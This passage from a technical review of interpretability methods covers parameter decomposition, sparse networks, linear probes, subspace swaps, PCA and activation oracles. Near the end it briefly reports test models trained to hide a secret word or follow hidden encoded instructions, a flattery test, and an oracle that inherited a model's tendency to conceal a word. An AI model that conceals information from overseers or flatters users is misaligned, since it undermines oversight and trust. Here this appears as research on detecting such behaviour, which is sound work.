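Modeling the curve has had limited practical value too. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts such as animals, countries, days and years in four models, and used each to steer the models' text. Fitted curves did about as well as the best flat methods, but they work only for concepts whose values have an order. Flat subspaces beat single directions mainly because they started from the concept's average activation instead of from zero. No method consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

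### When could a curved account be wrong?

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so fitting one to seven weekday averages is not evidence of a manifold. With enough bends, a curve can pass close to every activation in a dataset, which would make any representation count as one-dimensional. Csordás and colleagues note that any invertible function of an activation could serve as a set of features. If a researcher can choose the curve after seeing the data, no activation could be evidence against the account. As with an SAE of unlimited size, the length of the code has to include the description of the curve.

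The looser definitions in use add to the problem. Engels and colleagues had to treat irreducibility as a matter of degree, which they admit may be subjective. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

The calendar order is stronger evidence than a good fit. If the seven days were placed at random around a center, they would fall in calendar order, in either direction, only once in 360 times. The twelve months would do so about once in 20 million, so the order is unlikely to be chance. But it might only reflect that neighboring days and months occur in similar text. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in training data can produce such circles.

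A more demanding test is to fit a curve to the years 1900–1939 and 1950–1999, then check whether it predicts where the 1940s fall and whether a flat subspace with as many fitted parameters does worse. To support continuity, researchers would also need to find inputs that naturally land between the fitted points, and show that interventions in early layers produce intermediate behavior. The weekday ring has the right order but failed both of these continuity tests, so a claim of continuous structure can be shown to be wrong if its proponents specify the curve in advance.

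## Can explaining weights get round dense activations?

A network's weights can sometimes reveal structure that its activations don't. Suppose a layer's input is a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. By the rotation argument, no statistic of the cloud favors any set of directions. But if the layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$ for 30 neurons, its output depends on this broadband input only through the 30 numbers $w_i \cdot x$. We can read the directions $w_i$ from the weights, and the 70 dimensions perpendicular to them have no effect on the layer.

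Real networks are harder to read this way, because single neurons respond to unrelated things and one computation can involve many neurons. To get around this, researchers have tried either splitting the weights of an ordinary network into meaningful parts or training networks that are sparse from the start.

### What activations can't show

PCA, ICA and SAEs all find patterns that describe one layer's activations well. These patterns may differ from the units the network computes with, and it is easy to construct examples where they do.

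- A network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always lie on a complicated curve in its data, but it processes them as if they were unrelated. The curve appears in the activations, although the network makes no use of it.
- A curve occupies ten dimensions, and an SAE covers it with 500 short segments. The network might cover the same curve with 100 directions that are coarse in most places and fine where later layers need precision. The activations don't show where that is.
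- Objects are red or blue and square or round, and later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn "red square", "blue circle" and so on, because this needs one active latent per object instead of two.
- Ten ReLU neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the output weights add them up. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output, but PCA or an SAE has no reason to pick it.

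In the color example, which code the SAE learns depends on how many features are active at once. If $k$ features of each type are active, a code for combinations needs $k^2$ active latents and a code for separate features needs $2k$, so the separate code is sparser when $k$ is above 2. In either case, training selects the code for its sparsity, which has no necessary connection to how later layers use the activation.

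The $x^2$ example is the most relevant to broadband activations, because it shows how energy can spread into directions that the network never uses. If the layer computes only one function, the output weights show which direction matters. But a layer with 40,000 neurons could compute 80,000 such functions using overlapping groups of ten neurons, and then no single row or column of the weights would reveal any of them.

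There are good objections to this critique. Steering and ablation can show whether a network uses a direction, which mostly deals with the unused curve. They work less well for telling the right direction from a similar one, since both would change the output in the expected way. Knowing that a network represents red squares is also useful, even if it handles color and shape separately. The usual reply is that the same defense would justify studying single neurons, which describe the activations exactly but still have to be assembled into features.

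A third objection is that an explanation of the weights must at some point refer to the inputs, because the same weights could be harmless on one kind of data and dangerous on another. There are also options between explaining weights and explaining activations, such as analyzing gradients. In the $x^2$ example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations always points along the direction that matters, so PCA on gradients finds it immediately.

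The examples therefore show that a good description of the activations isn't enough to identify the network's own units, but not that studying activations is hopeless.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C .$$

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that meet three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers.

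In the toy model of superposition from the first section, for example, the matrix $W$ stores five features in two dimensions, so it has two rows and five columns. When only the third feature is active, $Wx$ is a multiple of the third column, and setting the other four columns to zero wouldn't change it. The natural components are therefore five matrices that each contain one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition can't find them, because $W$ has rank 2 and the method returns at most two components.

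Braun and colleagues call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). At each training step, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two further losses penalize high rank and any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. In the toy model, the components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the columns of $W$, though they were about 11% too short.

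Another test network computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 separate inputs using only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to serve several functions. APD found 100 components, one for each function.

Parameter decomposition could help with dense activations because its components must add up to the original weights. Suppose a layer applies a linear map to a dense $d$-dimensional signal. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input using sparse latents, can keep improving its score by adding ever narrower latents. A parameter decomposition has only one matrix to divide up, so Braun and colleagues expect it to return a single component of rank $d$. They conclude that components can operate on inputs that are not sparse.

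APD was practical only for toy models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on tuning, especially the choice of $k$.

### Removing components at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. For every input, the SPD method uses a small learned function to predict the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and trains the result to give the same output as the original network. The multiplier is therefore always 1 when $g_c = 1$, and can be anything from 0 to 1 when $g_c = 0$. A penalty pushes the importances toward zero.

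The random strengths help detect subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose two subcomponents add +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that tests only joint removal could classify both as unimportant. With random strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, their sum is 3.5 instead of 0, and the training loss penalizes the error.

SPD's most interesting result corrects one from APD. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, both methods divided the input matrix into 100 parts. APD also divided the output matrix into about 100 parts, but SPD showed it to be a single dense component of rank 50, made of 50 subcomponents that are active together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of $k$, the number of active components. Fixing this number in advance had produced a plausible sparse account of a dense operation.

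SPD can therefore detect a dense mechanism, but it can't find meaningful axes inside one. If $U$ and $V$ hold the vectors $u_c$ and $v_c$ as columns, then for any invertible matrix $R$

$$UV^\top = (UR)\,(VR^{-\top})^\top ,$$

so infinitely many sets of 50 subcomponents add up to the same matrix. In the experiment, the 50 subcomponents did not line up with individual functions. This is the rotation problem again, now in the weights. It does little harm here, because "this matrix writes all the neurons' values back into the residual stream" is an adequate explanation of the whole component. For a dense component that did many different things at once, a comparable sentence would explain very little.

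### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. VPD still draws random strengths for the unimportant subcomponents, but it also searches for the strengths that disrupt the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them. A further penalty encourages subcomponents to be important on fewer tokens.

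They divided the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. An average token needs 205. The table shows how the next-token loss changes as the subcomponents a token doesn't need are weakened. Its last column gives the share of the original training compute that had been used when the model reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
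|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant ones removed | 2.94 | 12% |

In the last three rows, the loss rises steadily as the unimportant subcomponents are turned down, so they matter together even if the model can spare most of them individually. The 205 important ones perform only as well as a model that had completed 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is still a good score by the standards of the field. GPT-4 did about as badly with an SAE in place of a single layer, whereas VPD replaces all the decomposed matrices. (The comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.) The decomposition is also only moderately robust to its adversary. After the adversary had searched for 20 steps, the divergence between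 the decomposition's output distribution and the original's was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable.

The query matrix in the second layer's attention suggests how explaining weights could get round dense activations. It can have a rank of up to 768, but only 15 of its subcomponents are in use. If the decomposition is right, that layer's queries depend mainly on 15 numbers per token, however dense the residual stream is. The pattern is weaker across the whole model, whose 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432. If these matrices were all full rank, 10,000 rank-one pieces could not rebuild them completely.

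VPD can also find mechanisms that are almost always active. One query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens, and a matching key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, and their weights are spread over several attention heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect.

It is less clear that VPD could cope with many such mechanisms. In broadband computation, a layer would have many circuits and every token would use them all. In a discussion of the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the method's developers expected it to have trouble separating circuits under those conditions.

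VPD compared favorably with transcoders, but not decisively. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as many subcomponents, it still used only 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders used more latents almost in proportion to their size. VPD also had a lower loss for the same number of active parts, but not when they trained and evaluated the methods on matching objectives. Its results did depend less on the training objective. An AI judge rated the subcomponents about as coherent as transcoder latents when they excluded importances below 0.1.

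### Tying components to activation features

VPD may not work well in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with the paper's own method, ASPD. In the test, a language model was given four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

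| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

These results come from Cao and colleagues' own runs of a competing method, VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues designed to decompose a whole network at once. But Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulties. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they couldn't get standard VPD to reproduce one GPT-2 matrix accurately enough to include it in their circuit comparison.

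ASPD learns an SAE-like code for the residual stream at the same time as it decomposes the weights. Each latent switches one weight component on or off, so the reconstructed output of the matrix is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c ,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares $\hat{y}$ with the matrix's actual output, whereas VPD compares the final predictions of the whole network. This gives a more direct training signal in deep models, and adding it to VPD raised VPD's scores slightly.

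The components also support targeted edits. In Qwen3-8B, Cao and colleagues removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to all the others. This ratio was 6.7 times that for random components, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. In GPT-2, they decomposed all 72 weight matrices and recovered parts of a well-known circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence. Deleting one query–key pair from an attention head's weights suppressed most of the attention pattern that head was already known for.

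ASPD loses much of what made parameter decomposition attractive for dense activations. It fixes the average number of active components at 32 and selects them with a sparse code for the residual stream. It also drops the requirement that the components add up to the original matrix. If a matrix performed a dense operation, ASPD would still describe it with about 32 components per token, much as APD did with the output matrix in the toy network. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, and it probably makes sense to think of ASPD as a better transcoder.

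### Training networks to be sparse

In 2025, Leo Gao and co-authors trained transformers from scratch with sparse weights and activations. Yan and colleagues report that the circuits for specific tasks were substantially smaller and easier to understand than those in dense models with comparable loss. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

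It takes much less compute to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in five-layer models trained on simple children's stories. In their main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule lets only eight be active on each token. They measured interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini describe each neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it.

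| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.50 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.61 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.67 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.87 |

The circuits were small too. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". Keeping 11 MLP neurons and setting the rest to zero preserved 95% of that probability, and removing just those 11 reduced it to a fifth. On 15 further prompts, 14 circuits reached the 95% standard with at most 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. Korznikov and colleagues don't report how large the corresponding circuits are in the dense models.

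The cost is mainly width, since the sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense one with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss across 35 models as

$$L = 1.696\; M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires only about 2.3 times the width. That is encouraging, but the residual stream in these models has 256 dimensions and the text is very simple, so the exponents could be different at a useful scale. The rule also applies only to MLP neurons. The MLPs add at most 40 neuron vectors to the stream at each token, but nothing forces the attention outputs to have a sparse code.

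This network is a good test of the critique of activation-only methods because the correct units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the outputs of one MLP, with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest latents was 0.47. A transcoder, which was also given the MLP's input, had an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.71.

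The number of active features was low enough for recovery to be possible. By the compressed-sensing formula from the second section, recovering eight active features out of 8,192 requires about 121 dimensions if the dictionary is known and random, and the SAE had 256. The transcoder did better because it had information about the computation that the SAE lacked.

### Making an ordinary network sparser

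Instead of training a new network from scratch, one can start from an existing one. Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each intermediate unit reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The method does not require sparse activations. The units have no threshold, so in general all of them are active on every token.

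On single matrices in models up to the size of Qwen3.5-27B, these sparse factors needed fewer connections than transcoders or a modified VPD to reproduce the model's behavior on specific tasks. Exact factorizations with dense factors needed more connections than the sparse ones, so the benefit comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix into units. In GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, keeping about a third as many non-zero weights. The loss was 3.90, and fine-tuning the remaining weights reduced it to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of weights reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text. This comparison favors the factorization, which starts from a model that has already learned the language.

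If we measure a circuit's size by counting its connections, the result depends partly on the choice of axes. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a unit that writes to five coordinates could write to all of them after a rotation that doesn't change what the network computes. This is less of a problem for connections to MLP neurons, whose basis is privileged.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to attention. They added a gate to every connection between two tokens and fine-tuned the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times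 fewer connections between components. The activation at each token can stay as dense as before, but it can influence other tokens through far fewer connections.

### What do these methods still assume?

Parameter decomposition assumes that few mechanisms are in use, rather than that few features are active. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say they assume a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts. The toy models can't test this assumption, because their inputs are sparse and each input calls for only a few functions. The language model does test it, and the result is mixed. A small share of the subcomponents accounts for much of the computation on each token, but the rest contribute too much to ignore, perhaps through many weak interactions that add up.

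Evidence about activations doesn't settle whether a model uses only a few of its mechanisms on each token. A model may need about 97% of the residual stream's dimensions over a whole dataset, as Wang and colleagues found, but still read only a few directions on each token. A layer could also apply all of its mechanisms to a sparse activation.

These methods also depend on data. VPD learns from ordinary text which subcomponents are important, and a subcomponent that is never important there might matter on unusual inputs. The adversary doesn't address this, because it varies the subcomponents' strengths, not the text.

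A network trained to be sparse can also work differently from an ordinary network that performs equally well. Draye and colleagues give a small example with transformers that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary one spreads information about each digit over all the token positions, while one trained with a penalty on attention connections uses a simple circuit. Both get the right answer, but the simple circuit doesn't explain the ordinary network. Similarly, the circuits in a language model after sparse fine-tuning might not explain the original model, even though fine-tuning starts from the original weights.

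Korznikov and colleagues looked for a connection between dense and sparse networks by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mostly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. An ordinary layer should show this pattern if it is a compressed version of a wider sparse one.

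But the dense layer learned from a sparse teacher, so there was already some sparse structure to find. The experiment shows that a dense layer can hold a compressed sparse one, but not that ordinary training produces such layers. The more relevant test is to fit a wide sparse layer to an ordinary dense one, as a transcoder does. Braun and colleagues expect a transcoder to leave some error however many latents it has. As with SAEs, that error could come from the method or from computation that has no sparse description.

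## Can a dense activation be read without splitting it into features?

SAEs and parameter decomposition both require a network to use only a few features or mechanisms at a time. The alternative is to study what a subspace, or the whole activation, encodes and does without splitting it into features. This doesn't require a sparse code, but each of these methods provides narrower information than a list of features would.

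### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. All the weights can be non-zero, so a probe can combine evidence that is too weak to notice in any one coordinate.

Suppose a property shifts each of 2,304 coordinates by 0.1 standard deviations, with independent noise in each. A probe that reads one coordinate is right 52% of the time, and one that adds up 20 coordinates is right 59% of the time. Adding up all 2,304 separates the two classes by $0.1 \times \sqrt{2{,}304} = 4.8$ standard deviations, so the probe is right 99% of the time. The signal lies along a single direction, so an SAE could in principle have a latent for it. The probe's advantage is that the labels show which direction to use.

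If both classes have covariance $\Sigma$ and means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the best direction for Gaussian activations is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variance, so a direction with very little energy can have a large weight if the signal there is strong compared with the noise. Losing such a signal adds little to the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimise.

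Google DeepMind's 2025 research notes, by Smith and colleagues, compared linear probes with classifiers that use SAE latents on detecting harmful intent in prompts. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on. A classifier using one SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new kinds of prompts, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE's error contained information about harmful intent.

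In another 2025 study, Subhash Kantamneni and co-authors ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They expected SAE latents to help most when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. SAE-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers didn't consistently improve the results.

Both studies tested concepts that researchers already had labels for, which favors probes. They provide little evidence about finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to train an SAE.

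A probe's weights also don't show where the network stores a concept, and its accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose one coordinate holds a concept plus noise, $c + n$, and another holds only the noise, $n$. A probe that subtracts the second from the first recovers $c$ exactly, but half of its weight vector's squared length lies on a coordinate that carries no information about the concept. Later layers might also never read the probe's direction.

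### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

Researchers can test whether a network uses a subspace by changing the activation there and observing the output. Atticus Geiger and co-authors introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this in 2023. For example, when a sentence starts with "Mary and John" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". One hypothesis is that the network stores whether the repeated name came first or second. If so, copying that value from the version that starts with "John and Mary" should make GPT-2 answer "John".

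DAS runs the network on a base input and a source input, with activations $h_b$ and $h_s$, and replaces the base activation with

$$h' = h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace. The formula copies the source's value inside the subspace and leaves everything else unchanged. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and trains $R$ by gradient descent until the output matches what the hypothesis predicts.

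The rotation problem doesn't arise here because rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change the swap. The rotation replaces $R$ with $QR$ for some orthogonal $Q$, and $(QR)^\top QR = R^\top R$. A dense subspace can therefore have one clear role even if no axis inside it has a meaning. However, DAS needs a hypothesis in advance, and a successful swap doesn't explain how earlier layers computed the value.

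The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports scores around 85% for a simple reasoning task in the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used to find the subspace. It also describes an earlier result in which a small network carried out a symbolic algorithm exactly, but only in combinations of neurons.

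### When the wrong subspace passes the test

A swap can have the predicted effect even though the network never uses the subspace for that purpose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) calls this an interpretability illusion. The paper's toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. Normally, only $h_3$ affects the output, because $h_1$ isn't used and $h_2$ is always zero.

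Suppose we now swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with base input 1 and source input 5. The activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. The swap adds half of the difference in $h_1$ to each of the first two values of the base activation, giving $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the network stored its input along this direction. The output changes because the swap uses the difference in the first value, which is disconnected from the output, to change the second value, which can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it normally doesn't vary.

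Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then split each direction into a part that can affect the next step of the computation and a part that can't. The table shows how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it is reversed on average.

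| What they swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the readable part of the direction | 14% | 128% |
| Only the unreadable part | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, the direction works about as well without its unreadable part. In the MLP, removing that part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer, so this MLP evidently doesn't pass on the position of the names.

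The illusion is a particular risk for dense activations because so many directions in them could produce it. GPT-2's MLP output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected. Many of them probably vary with the property a researcher is looking for. After replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, Makelov and colleagues still found a direction in its hidden activations with an even stronger effect than the one in the table.

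They also found illusory directions that changed facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Every such swap has an equivalent small edit to the MLP's output weights. This might explain the earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that activations vary in disconnected directions in almost any network, and that a method that finds such structure has found a fact about the network's geometry. Their most specific objection is to the test in the table. In the toy network, $h_3$ alone is clearly the right direction, but only its readable part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, affects the output. Swapping along that part transfers 20% of the change, so the test would classify $h_3$ as illusory too.

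The objection holds, and the same calculation strengthens it. The illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If the readable part is first rescaled to unit length, both directions keep 100%. The test therefore can't separate them in the toy network, where the readable subspace has only one dimension. In GPT-2, the readable subspace has hundreds of dimensions, and the test does separate the two learned directions.

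Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction has an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The residual-stream direction reaches 74.8%. Their criticism is fair for the example with names, but it doesn't apply to the fact-changing directions, which did change the model's answers.

Someone who wants to know how the network normally gets its answer should exclude pathways that only an intervention can activate, though whether such pathways are "real" is partly a matter of definition. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where no other route can carry the signal past the intervention, and checking which components write to and read from the subspace.

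### Principal components as units

PCA needs only activations, unlike probes and DAS, which need a label or a hypothesis. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares principal components with single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, explaining 80% of the variance takes 42 components or 2,782 neurons. In most layers, removing the top components also reduced accuracy faster than removing the neurons with the most variance.

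The first of these results is weak evidence about interpretability, because the top 42 components always explain at least as much variance as any other 42 directions. The user test is more informative. For each component or neuron, Dey and colleagues picked points along its direction and found the image patches with the closest activations. They showed 22 people these patches in order and shuffled, and asked which sequence changed coherently. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer.

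The test is lenient, because recognising a smooth change is easier than saying what is changing. It also compares components only with neurons, and units from learned dictionaries are easier to interpret than neurons too. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), 481 people judged which of two images belonged with a set that strongly activated a unit. In two image classifiers, people did consistently better with dictionary units than with neurons, especially in deeper layers.

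A neuron in AlexNet can be a worse unit for interpretation than a principal component and still be better than a random direction. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the activations of a convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated activations were just as useful for classification, but the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%.

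PCA can also miss directions that matter. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built a bank of edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, while ICA recovered all three. They suggest that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular. They judged the results by looking at images, so the findings are somewhat subjective.

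Principal components have done less well in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, at steering models and detecting concepts. PCA sometimes beats SAEs at locating where a model stores a variable, but simple supervised methods generally do better than either.

For a broadband activation there is a more basic difficulty, which is that components with similar variances aren't reproducible. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and the $k$-th variance is proportional to $k^{-1.2}$, as in the feed-forward spectra of Jha and Reagen. With a million independent tokens, sampling noise tilts the $k$-th component by about

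$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}} \cdot \frac{k}{1.2 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} \text{ radians},$$

as long as the angle is small. That is 6° for the 66th component. By around the 600th, the formula gives nearly a full radian, so each component is mostly a mixture of its neighbors and would look different in another sample. The subspace that the first 600 span is much more stable than the later components within it. PCA can therefore identify a large subspace reliably without identifying units inside it.

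### Asking another model what an activation means

A language model can also take the whole activation as input and describe it in words. Alexander Pan and co-authors proposed training a model to answer questions about activations in 2024, under the name LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer they add an activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

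$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of any magnitude, but it discards that magnitude, so an oracle given one activation can't read a quantity that the model encodes only by magnitude.

The oracle is trained to answer questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives), answer yes-or-no questions from existing classification datasets, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after those the activations came from. The last task needs no labels, so it can use any text. The training data has about a million examples in total, and training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end GPU.

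The best tests involve hidden information that researchers already know. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model followed hidden instructions in an encoded part of its prompt, and the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tasks, counting methods that only prompt the model. The oracles' training included no activations from the altered models.

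These are hard questions, and the secret word never appears in the text. On easier questions, an oracle can use a shortcut called text inversion. It infers the nearby text from the activation and answers from that text, as any capable model could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this shortcut. It also finds that oracles' answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that oracles confidently make up details when pressed for them.

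Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the problem to training questions whose answers aren't in the activation, which teach the oracle to guess. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half. These questions are hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from its activations. Together with activations from several layers and other changes, they raised the average score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Doubling the strength of the inserted activation raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. Another group's oracle, in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), receives activations from every layer.

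Some of the poor results came from how researchers questioned the oracle. In a test for flattery, the original oracle scored 50%, the same as guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But its probability of answering "yes" tended to be higher when that was the right answer, with an AUC of 0.83. Sampling several answers also helps. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten samples per case and kept the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, though only 19.4% of the cases remained.

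Checking for agreement won't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle built from a model that had learned to hide a particular word. The oracle rarely recovers that word from the model's activations. This failure is specific to an oracle that inherited the tendency not to say the word, so the activations can still contain the information. An oracle's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

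A simple probe may still be the better choice where one is possible. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracles consistently failed to outperform linear probes, even after extra training on specific tasks. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this by requiring that the description be good enough to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model. The first turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the second turns the text back into an activation. Ordinary regression trains the second copy, and reinforcement learning trains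 the first, with the reward

$$-\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|_2^2 .$$

Both copies start by learning from summaries of the preceding text, which already explain 30–40% of the variance. Further training raises this to 60–80%. (All activations have unit length, so huge activations can't dominate the score.)

This result bears on whether the activations are broadband. By a standard result in information theory, explaining 70% of the variance of a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions takes at least

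$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 0.87\,d$$

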